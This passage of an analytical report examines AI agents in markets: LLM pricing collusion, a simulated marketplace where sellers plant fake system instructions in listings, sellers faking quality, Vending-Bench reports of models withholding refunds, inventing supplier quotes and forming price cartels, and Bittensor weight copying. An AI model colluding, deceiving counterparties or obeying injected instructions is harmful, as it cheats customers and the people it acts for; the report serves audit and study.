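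Asking a model whether it would collude is even less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no. A cautious merchant might have accepted that answer and let a similar model set its prices.

Written plans can still help an auditor decide what to test. If an agent writes in its notes that it will answer any cut below 1.70 with a price war, the auditor can force a rival's price down to 1.65 and see whether the agent does so.

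### When the sellers differ

In many of these experiments, both sellers use the same model and the same prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested how much the results depend on that by running the two-seller game with an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and varying the discount factor in its prompt.

Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, with an index of 0.73. Two impatient agents, which counted only the current period, settled at 1.47. This comparison is a kind of placebo test, and it suggests that the patient agents were not just applying a fixed markup. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price.

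The price rose by only 7% when both agents were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices. The standard theory explains why missing data should matter. If a seller notices cheating only with probability ρ, its rival needs a discount factor of at least

δ = 7.5 / (7.5 + 11.4ρ)

to resist undercutting the monopoly price. For ρ = 1 this is the earlier threshold of 0.40. It rises to 0.57 if the seller notices half of all cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten.

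The same theory predicts no collusion between a patient seller and an impatient one. Nothing can deter a seller that ignores the future, so the price should fall to 1.47, not 1.62. In the game that Keppo and colleagues show in detail, the impatient agent charged about 1.60 when its best response was about 1.55. This cost it only about 1% of its profit, so the agent may simply have been imprecise. Imprecision could also explain some of the price increase in the other games. Keppo and colleagues measured prices and deliberately did not try to identify the mechanism, so the natural next experiment would be to force a price cut.

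They also report that collusion breaks up as more sellers join. Their figures exaggerate this effect because every price is compared with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. The table gives the published price increase and the increase over the competitive price for the actual number of sellers. The last column gives the index recalculated in the same way.

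| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Published increase | Corrected increase | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price, and four charged about as much above the competitive price as two did. With five sellers, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. The 1.51 is the average of the lowest final price in each game, so typical prices were probably somewhat higher. The index shows that four or five sellers ended further from the monopoly price than two or three did, but 15% above the competitive price is still much more than the published 3%.

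Differences between the models themselves have a weaker effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one, the price was still 21% above the competitive level, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that each model has its own tendency to collude, and that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion. Only markets where every seller used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In the mixed markets, models with a weaker tendency to raise prices earned more. DeepSeek's model earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

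Requiring competitors to use different AI providers would therefore do little to prevent collusion if nothing else changed. Limiting access to rivals' prices looks more promising on this evidence, though the 7% figure comes from only ten games, all with one model.

### Two sellers with one adviser

Theory gives more reason to worry about a shared model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies two sellers who follow the advice of the same model, which its provider periodically retrains on the results. Each seller charges a high or low price in each period. When the value of the high price, r in the paper, is 1.5, the sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5.

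The model favors the high price with probability θ. It gives each seller the price it favors with probability ρ, which here measures how consistent the model's answers are. θ goes up if the high price has earned more on average since the last retraining, and goes down otherwise.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and each seller's answer departs from the model's leaning independently. With ρ = 0.9, when a seller gets the high recommendation, its rival gets it too 82% of the time, and the seller earns 2.73 on average. A seller with the low recommendation earns 2.27 on average, because its rival usually charges the low price as well. Retraining therefore pushes the model towards high prices. With ρ = 0.7, the sellers' prices differ more often. A seller then earns 2.37 on average at the high price and 2.63 at the low price, so retraining pushes the model towards low prices.

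Cao and Hu prove that competition is the only stable outcome when ρ is below a threshold. Above it, both competition and high prices are stable, and the model's initial leaning determines which one the market reaches. With ρ = 0.9 and θ = 0.05, for example, the low price earns slightly more and the market becomes competitive. If the provider retrains on small batches of data, chance can push the market from one outcome towards the other. Larger batches make this less likely, so infrequent retraining helps preserve high prices once the model leans that way.

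Firms have good reasons to want consistent answers, so many reduce the randomness in a model's output. In this theory, doing so raises ρ and can move the market above the threshold. Nobody has tested the theory on deployed models, and it requires that sellers follow the model's advice and that the provider trains on their results. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the providers excluded the queries from training, so this feedback can't explain the high prices they found.

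This mechanism involves no punishment. A seller that ignored the advice and undercut would earn 3.5 instead of 3, and its rival would keep following the model. Under Tran and Yu's definition this isn't collusion, and Cao and Hu dropped the word from the title of their June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*. A forced price cut would correctly show that nobody was enforcing the price, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. To find that, an auditor would have to request many recommendations from the model for each seller and check whether the sellers' recommendations rise and fall together.

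The revision adds that using several AI providers, adding noise to the recommendations or following them less closely would push the market towards competition. A second provider helps less if its model has similar biases to the first provider's. Some similarity is likely because, as Cao and Hu point out, AI companies train on much of the same public text, and some train smaller models on the output of larger ones.

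## Simulated marketplaces of language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, each agent faces fixed rivals and chooses only a price. A buyer in a real marketplace has to find sellers, choose which to contact, compare their offers and perhaps complain afterwards. Each step has its own rules, and a seller can try to exploit any of them. It might fill its description with false claims, answer before its rivals do, or abandon an account once the account has many bad ratings. To study such behaviour, researchers have begun to simulate whole markets with language models as both buyers and sellers.

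### Microsoft's restaurant market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source marketplace simulator built at Microsoft. Assistant agents shop for customers and service agents answer for businesses, all through a central server. The agents have five actions: both kinds can send messages and fetch new ones, only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can propose orders. The simulator has no refunds or reviews.

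The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. A search returns only names and descriptions, so the assistant has to ask businesses about anything else. The customer's surplus from an order is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set V, the value of a suitable order, at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who buys it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music and the customer wanted some, the customer loses the whole $10.

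Bansal and colleagues compared total customer surplus with what simple rules would achieve. With keyword search, the commercial models did better than choosing either a random business with the right menu or the cheapest such business. When the search gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. For these two models, most of the loss therefore came from failing to find suitable businesses, not from choosing badly among them.

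Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced total surplus in the restaurant market by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better purchases. The size of these losses depends partly on the choice of V. A customer who pays 10% above the average price loses 10% of the usual surplus if V is twice the average price, but 20% if V is 1.5 times the average price.

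### The first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order in which offers arrive affects the assistant's choice. Depending on the model and the market, the assistant chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10 to 30 times advantage for the business that answers first, but the advantage was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the bias was weakest. There, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

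The abstract calls this an advantage for "response speed over quality", but the test may not have measured quality. Bansal and colleagues don't say whether the competing offers differed, and in their related test of search rankings the three businesses were identical. If the offers were identical here too, the customer lost nothing when the assistant took the first one, and a busy person might have done the same. The test would then show that assistants stop looking once they have an acceptable offer, but not that they pass up better ones.

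The search experiment is indirect evidence that the habit does harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads to more poor offers early in the process, which the assistants then accept. An auditor could test this directly by delaying one of several otherwise identical offers and lowering its price until the assistant chooses it. That discount would show how much a slow seller has to give up to compete with a fast one.

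Even GPT-4.1's weaker bias would give sellers a strong incentive to answer quickly. Suppose three contractors each make a profit of 3 credits per job. Out of 100 requests, a contractor that always answers first wins 60 jobs, and one that always answers last wins about 13. Moving from last to first would add about 140 credits in profit, so the slowest contractor would pay up to 1.4 credits per request for a faster system. If buyers always took the first offer, it would pay up to 3 credits per request, its entire profit on a job. Spending that money on better work would then win it no jobs, because its offer would still arrive last.

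If all three contractors buy equally fast systems, each comes first a third of the time and wins about 33 jobs. They would have won as many, and saved the money, if they had all stayed equally slow. A cheaper way to answer quickly is to send a standard offer before checking whether the right crew is available. Customers then lose out, because an order that misses one requirement is worth nothing to them in this market.

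The simulated sellers didn't enter such a race, because nothing in the market required them to learn from past sales. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one in a different setting. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

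### Placement and wording

Position in the search results mattered less than the order of offers. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of position. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. A seller who paid for the top position would therefore have lost customers who used Qwen3-4B.

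Bansal and colleagues then let a business lie in its description. It could claim a Michelin listing, invent reviews or warn of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. It could also include text disguised as a system instruction to choose this business. In a stronger version of that attack, the fake instruction included an emergency alert and a claim that rivals were under FBI investigation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger fake instruction had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses with invented credentials or reviews.

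In a market without refunds or ratings, a lie that fools only some buyers is still profitable if the others ignore it. A seller who doesn't know which model is buying would therefore write for the one that is easiest to fool. The tactics came from a fixed list, so sellers might gain more by searching for the most profitable wording. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may react differently.

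Having many sellers can help a buyer detect lies if the buyer compares what they say. Anthropic tested this with an agent that relied on four scripted scouts to choose between routes. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Most assistants in Microsoft's market contacted few businesses, so they would have had little to compare.

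### Sellers who lie about quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, study sellers who lie about the goods themselves. In their simulator, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o (a 2024 model), trade for ten rounds. Each seller decides what quality to make and what quality to advertise. A high-quality unit costs $4 to make and a low-quality one $2. The platform sets the price at $8 for units advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying.

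| Made | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality | Low | −$1 | $9 |

In the basic version, buyers rate each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the ratings become public after a delay. From a certain round on, sellers can re-enter the market with a clean record. The second version adds *warrants*, which let a seller back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality unit can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

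If buyers challenge a fraction p of the warranted fakes, a fake earns $(6 − 8p) on average. Lei and colleagues compare this with the $4 profit on an honest high-quality unit and conclude that honesty pays better once p exceeds 25%. However, a seller can spend only $18 per round on production, enough for nine fakes or four high-quality units. Nine fakes earn $(54 − 72p) and four honest units earn $16, so p has to exceed about 53% for honesty to pay better, assuming the deposit doesn't come out of the same $18.

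When the marketplace relied on ratings alone, the sellers cheated without being told to. In one set of runs, they listed an average of 131.6 fakes per run, or 26% of all listings, and reset their identities 10.6 times. However, their instructions included a worked example showing the profit from making a low-quality product and advertising it as high-quality, so they didn't have to discover the exploit themselves.

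In every round, Lei and colleagues also asked each seller about five weaknesses of rating systems. Every answer favoured switching to low quality if the round were the last. In 63.4% of answers, the seller would reset its identity to escape bad ratings, and in 43.4% it would exploit buyers before any ratings existed. Sellers favoured cutting prices to gain a good reputation quickly in 23.2% of answers, and cheating while ratings were delayed in 16.2%.

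Lei and colleagues treat these answers as evidence of intent, but the recorded fakes and identity resets are better evidence. The questions were hypothetical and offered only two options. The identity question described the seller as having already committed fraud, whether or not it had, and the reputation question was about price cuts that the market doesn't allow.

### What the warrants changed

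Lei and colleagues compared the two versions of the market, then repeated the comparison after posting bad news to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment they couldn't meet. The table gives averages over five runs.

| News posted to sellers | Fakes sold, ratings only | Fakes sold, with warrants | Buyers' surplus, ratings only | Buyers' surplus, with warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
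| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without any news, the warrants cut the number of fakes by more than two thirds and nearly doubled the buyers' surplus. The sellers' total profit also rose, from $1,234 to $1,625, because they made more high-quality goods. The warrants made little difference to the number of fakes in the price war.

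According to the published totals, however, no seller lost a deposit. The 14 fakes sold in the market with warrants earned $84, exactly the $6 each that a fake earns if nobody challenges it. Either the sellers didn't offer warrants on these fakes or the buyers didn't challenge them, unless the totals omit the penalties.

Bad ratings didn't cost the sellers anything either, because the buyers had enough money to buy every unit on offer, and did. Lei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a profit-maximizing seller would therefore sell only fakes, without warrants if it could. It would earn $54 per round from nine fakes, while the average seller earned about $12 with ratings alone and $16 with warrants.

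The payoffs therefore can't explain why the sellers became more honest. The sellers seem to have responded to the description of a penalty, even though a dishonest seller could avoid it by not offering a warrant. This may reassure a platform whose sellers all use GPT-4o with similar instructions, but agents trained to maximize their own profits would be more likely to notice the loophole.

The bad news had an even larger effect than the warrants. With ratings alone, it coincided with a fall from 45.8 fakes to fewer than 10, although Lei and colleagues expected financial pressure to encourage cheating. The sellers in these runs could also talk to each other, which they apparently couldn't do in the comparison without news, so the conversations may have caused the fall. The results also varied without any news. Two sets of runs with ratings alone produced 45.8 and 131.6 fakes, although their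 rules look the same. An auditor shouldn't take any of these figures as the rate at which GPT-4o cheats.

### Pricing agreements among several sellers

The sellers in TruthMarketTwin can't set their own prices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed only on price. Each bought the same product at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

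Without the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't show it. If customers always bought from the cheapest seller, competing sellers would also match prices, at or just above the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic doesn't say how far above 10 the agents' prices settled. It also doesn't name the models, give the number of runs or report forcing one agent to cut its price to see whether the others would punish it. The written agreements are stronger evidence of collusion, although agents can break them.

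### Vending machines and broken truces

Agents often broke such agreements in a simulation by Andon Labs, a start-up. In the single-player version, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other, according to TechFeed.

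Scoring an agent only on its bank balance directly rewards some kinds of misconduct, such as refusing to pay refunds or lying to suppliers to get discounts. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 5 had done both. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs and invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers.

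Opus 5 also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. It then broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later made similar proposals. The truce counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model agreed to, since a model that agrees to more has more chances to break one.

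Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one broken agreement. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to charge less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14.

Such an agreement is fragile because a machine can gain by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose three machines share 30 customers a day, who all buy from the cheapest or split evenly in a tie. At $2.15, each machine earns $6.50 a day. If Sol charged $2.14, it would earn $19.20 on the first day. If the others then matched its price, each machine would earn $6.40 a day from the second day on. Sol would gain $12.70 on the first day and lose 10 cents a day afterwards, so its rivals would have to match its price for 127 days to cancel the gain. To deter Sol, they would have to threaten a much lower price.

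Customers benefit when sellers break a price agreement, so the number of broken agreements measures dishonesty towards rivals, not harm to customers. To measure that harm, an auditor needs the prices customers paid while the agreements held. For example, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an Arena test from February 2026 and that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

It is also unclear how much the misconduct helped Opus 5. Its best result, an average balance of about $11,182, comes from the single-player version, where it had no rivals to collude with. TechFeed reports that it finished second in the Arena round of 24 July with about $7,000, behind Sol with $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with $3,200.

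Earlier results are mixed on whether honest agents perform worse. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April with honest tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models but performed worse.

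The prompt may encourage misconduct too. An outside page of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes the version used to test Claude Mythos Preview, in which only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year and the others faced shutdown. An agent can then benefit from ruining a rival even if doing so earns it no money. A company deploying a sales agent would be unlikely to include such a threat, so an auditor should repeat the test without it.

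Comparisons between models also rest on few runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Part of the difference may arise because Fable 5 communicated more, sending about six times as many emails to other agents. Even after allowing for that, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

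### From simulated to real markets

Agents may behave differently when they know a market isn't real. Lei and colleagues' prompt told each seller that it was in a "multi-round online marketplace simulation" and that its only objective was profit. An agent might treat a false listing as a legitimate move in such a simulation. But an agent that suspects a safety test might behave better than it would in a real market. The published results don't show which effect is stronger. An auditor could get some idea by running the same market with the operator's real instructions and no mention of a simulation.

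Filling a market with copies of one model can also give misleading results, because the copies often make the same choices and ten GPT-4o sellers can't be treated as ten independent competitors. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety among deployed agents because they will have different instructions and histories, and often different models.

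Microsoft's researchers generated businesses around each customer's order, so some shop always had the right items. A real market may have no suitable seller, and a good buying agent has to recognise this and buy nothing.

Results about a single agent's habits are easier to check than results about a whole market. An operator can check whether its buying agent takes the first offer by connecting it to Magentic Marketplace, which works with any agent that can call its server, and rerunning the test. Rates of cheating and collusion depend much more on who else is in the market and what they can lose, so to estimate them an auditor needs evidence from real transactions, such as the trade between Anthropic employees' agents.

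## Records of deployed agent markets

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let copies of Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 trades worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic also used the market to test what happens when some people have a better agent than others.

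### What a stronger agent is worth

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the employee later received the final balance as a gift card. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

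Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same employees and items. In Runs A and D, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The employees didn't know until the end that only the deals in Run A would count.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
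|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Because Haiku was assigned at random, the difference in the number of deals is good evidence of a causal effect. The price effects are less certain because they are based on comparing the same items across runs, using only items that sold, and the model may have influenced which items sold and to whom. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effects. At an average price of about $20, they amount to 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers.

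Two extra deals per person is a lot, since the average participant made between five and six in each run. But giving everyone Opus wouldn't necessarily add two deals each, because Opus agents may have reached the best items first and made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The totals are consistent with this. Run A, with only Opus agents, produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged about 199, even though around half the agents in two of them used Haiku.

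The losing side apparently didn't notice, though they may have felt a difference too small for a survey of this size to detect. Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four runs and asked them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, which could easily be chance. The true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. The satisfaction scores are just as imprecise, and are compatible with an advantage for Opus of up to 0.7 points. In an ordinary market, people would find it even harder to notice a difference because they would see only one result.

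People also rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average could be near 4 even if many deals were unfair, because deals unfair to buyers and deals unfair to sellers cancel out.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for asking price. The employees chose their own instructions, so this comparison isn't an experiment.

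Every agent traded under the same rules, so the price gap came from the agents' ability, not a fault in the rules. But all the evidence about the gap comes from trades that nobody carried out, because the one run with real exchanges had no Haiku agents. The traders were colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the experiment gives little indication of how often agents would cheat strangers.

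### Pricing software at German fuel stations

Firms choose their own pricing software, so researchers who study real prices have to separate the software's effect from the firms' reasons for buying it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) does this for German fuel stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The software is older than the language models in recent pricing experiments, but drivers paid the prices it set.

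Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing that suggested automation. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. A station might have adopted it because local conditions were changing, and those conditions could also have affected its profit margin. To avoid this problem, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since headquarters is unlikely to buy software for a whole brand because of conditions at one station.

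In a 2020 working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competition. In two-station markets, margins didn't change if only one station adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

This pattern is hard to explain without reference to competition. If the software only forecast demand better or cut costs, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. The brand-level comparison could still be misleading if brands that bought the software also made another change that matters only where there are rivals, such as promising to match prices.

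The study doesn't show how the software raised margins. To find out, someone would have to force a price cut at one station and watch how the other responds. The researchers also had no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively. Still, the results show that the danger found in pricing simulations also exists in real markets.

### Ratings in public registries

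ERC-8004, the standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, produces a much larger public record. By 13 May 2026, three blockchains held about 173,000 agent registrations and 155,000 ratings, according to data that Xiong and colleagues collected. *AgentValve* points out that more than 98% of the ratings include neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, so an auditor cannot tell from those ratings whether the reviewer bought anything. This makes it hard to learn from the record whether a better rating brings an agent more business.

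The numbers also measure different things, because the standard lets reviewers record ratings, response times, revenue or yes-or-no answers in the same field. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those reported revenue. On Ethereum, some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100 under the same label. If one client records a 1 to show that an agent is reachable and another rates it 95 out of 100, the agent's plain average is 48, so an honest agent can look bad even if nobody attacks it.

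Excluding the reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as coordinated leaves many agents with no ratings at all.

| Blockchain | Rated agents | Average ratings per reviewer | Agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 4.9 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 387.4 | 77.9% |
| Base | 28,592 | 40.0 | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. Some of the coordination could have an innocent explanation. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also paid its users' first network fees, their wallets would all trace back to one funder, which was the study's main sign of coordination. Shared funding of this kind wouldn't make the ratings false, though they still might not be independent.

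A plain average is easy to manipulate, even when ratings are limited to 0–100, because most agents have so few ratings that one more makes a large difference. An agent with two ratings that average 86 reaches 90.7 with one more rating of 100. *AgentValve* reports that, for labels used as ratings, a single top rating pushes the median agent past a threshold of 90 on all three blockchains.

The standard specifies a separate registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excludes the registry because it held no meaningful data. Buyers therefore need another source of evidence that an agent does good work.

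### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI services in its own token, TAO, and builds the evaluation of those services into its payment rule. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active *subnets* in March 2026, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text or images. It valued all TAO at about $3.4 billion, so participants have good reason to look for weaknesses in the payment rule.

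Each subnet has up to 256 participants. *Miners* do the work and *validators* score it. Miners receive 41% of the subnet's new tokens, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%. A validator's influence and pay depend on its *stake*, the tokens locked up behind it. Other token holders can add to a validator's stake in return for a share of its earnings.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) sets out the rule for paying miners. Each validator scores the miners by dividing 100 points among them, and the network collects these scores every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have given or exceeded, and ignores any points above it. Miners then share their 41% in proportion to the remaining points, weighted by the validators' stakes. A validator with a small stake therefore can't raise a colluding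 miner's pay much by giving it a very high score.

Validators earn tokens by supporting miners that turn out to be well paid. The network spreads the effect of new scores over several periods, but if the scores stay the same and it fully discards points above the limit, the formulas simplify. Validator i's share of the validators' pool becomes

SᵢTᵢ / (sum of SₖTₖ over all validators k)

where S is a validator's stake and T is the fraction of its points that count. A validator therefore loses money whenever it gives a miner a higher score than the majority will support, even if it is right about the miner.

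### Copying other validators

The rule rewards agreement, and until recently the scores were public as soon as validators submitted them. Suppose four validators with equal stake score two miners, X and Y. Three are honest, and the fourth submits its guess at the limits without evaluating either miner.

| Validator | Points for X | Points for Y | Points that count | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
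| Honest 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 23.7% |
| Honest 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 26.3% |
| Honest 3 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 23.7% |
| Copier | 60 | 40 | 100 | 26.3% |

The limits are 60 for X and 40 for Y, so two of the honest validators lose 10 points each. The copier loses nothing and earns 11% more than those two, though one honest validator does as well as the copier. With dozens of miners, no honest validator is likely to match the limit for every miner, so the copier can earn more than any of them. It also doesn't have to test the miners.

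Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, says that many large validators copied other validators' weights and that the best copiers earned more per token than any single honest validator. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that new validators were tempted to copy because they needed good returns to attract other people's tokens, but needed a large stake to earn those returns. Copying let them show good returns immediately. Token holders who chose validators by their returns then gave more voting power to validators that evaluated nothing.

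Scores can still be accurate when some validators copy them, as long as enough others evaluate the miners' work. But as more validators copy, the scores depend on fewer real evaluations, and it takes longer to find good new miners or stop paying bad ones. If every validator copied, the scores would never respond to changes in the miners' work.

### Hiding the scores for a while

To discourage validators from copying each other's scores, Bittensor has them submit encrypted scores, which the network reveals and uses only after a set number of periods. A copier can therefore see only older scores. If the miners' performance has changed in the meantime, the copied scores no longer match the majority's and the copier earns less. A later version of the feature launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*.

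Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) used historical data from 30 subnets to test whether delaying the release of validators' scores makes copying them less profitable. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible scores, and compared its earnings per token with those of the median validator. On 20 subnets, the copier fell below the median once the delay was long enough, which ranged from 1.2 hours on five subnets to 22.8 hours on two. On the other ten, no delay tested was long enough.

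A copier that gave up and put its tokens behind an honest validator would pay that validator a commission, which was 18% by default. It would therefore do better to keep copying unless its earnings fell below 82% of the median, which didn't happen on any subnet. On five where the delay worked well, the copier still earned about 95% of the median. This comparison leaves out what an honest validator pays for its evaluations. If they cost more than 5% of its income, the copier would still earn more after costs.

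The data cover about 13,700 blocks, or less than two days. The longest delays last around half that period, so there is little evidence behind the results for them. The simulation also assumes that honest validators would have submitted the same scores under the new rule.

Delays also harm new miners, who wait longer for recognition and may lose their place in the subnet before they get it. Bittensor concedes that if the ranking of miners hardly changes, old scores remain accurate and no delay can make copying unprofitable. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (July 2024) proposed a larger penalty alongside the delay, so that copiers would prefer either to evaluate miners themselves or to back someone who does.

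Evidence from the live network is thinner. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports a stake-management company's claim that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is now negligible. The company credits its own system along with Bittensor's changes. Even equal returns would favour copying, because copiers have lower costs. A convincing test would compare the change in copiers' earnings on subnets that introduced the delay with the change over the same period on subnets that hadn't yet done so.

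### Concentrated stakes

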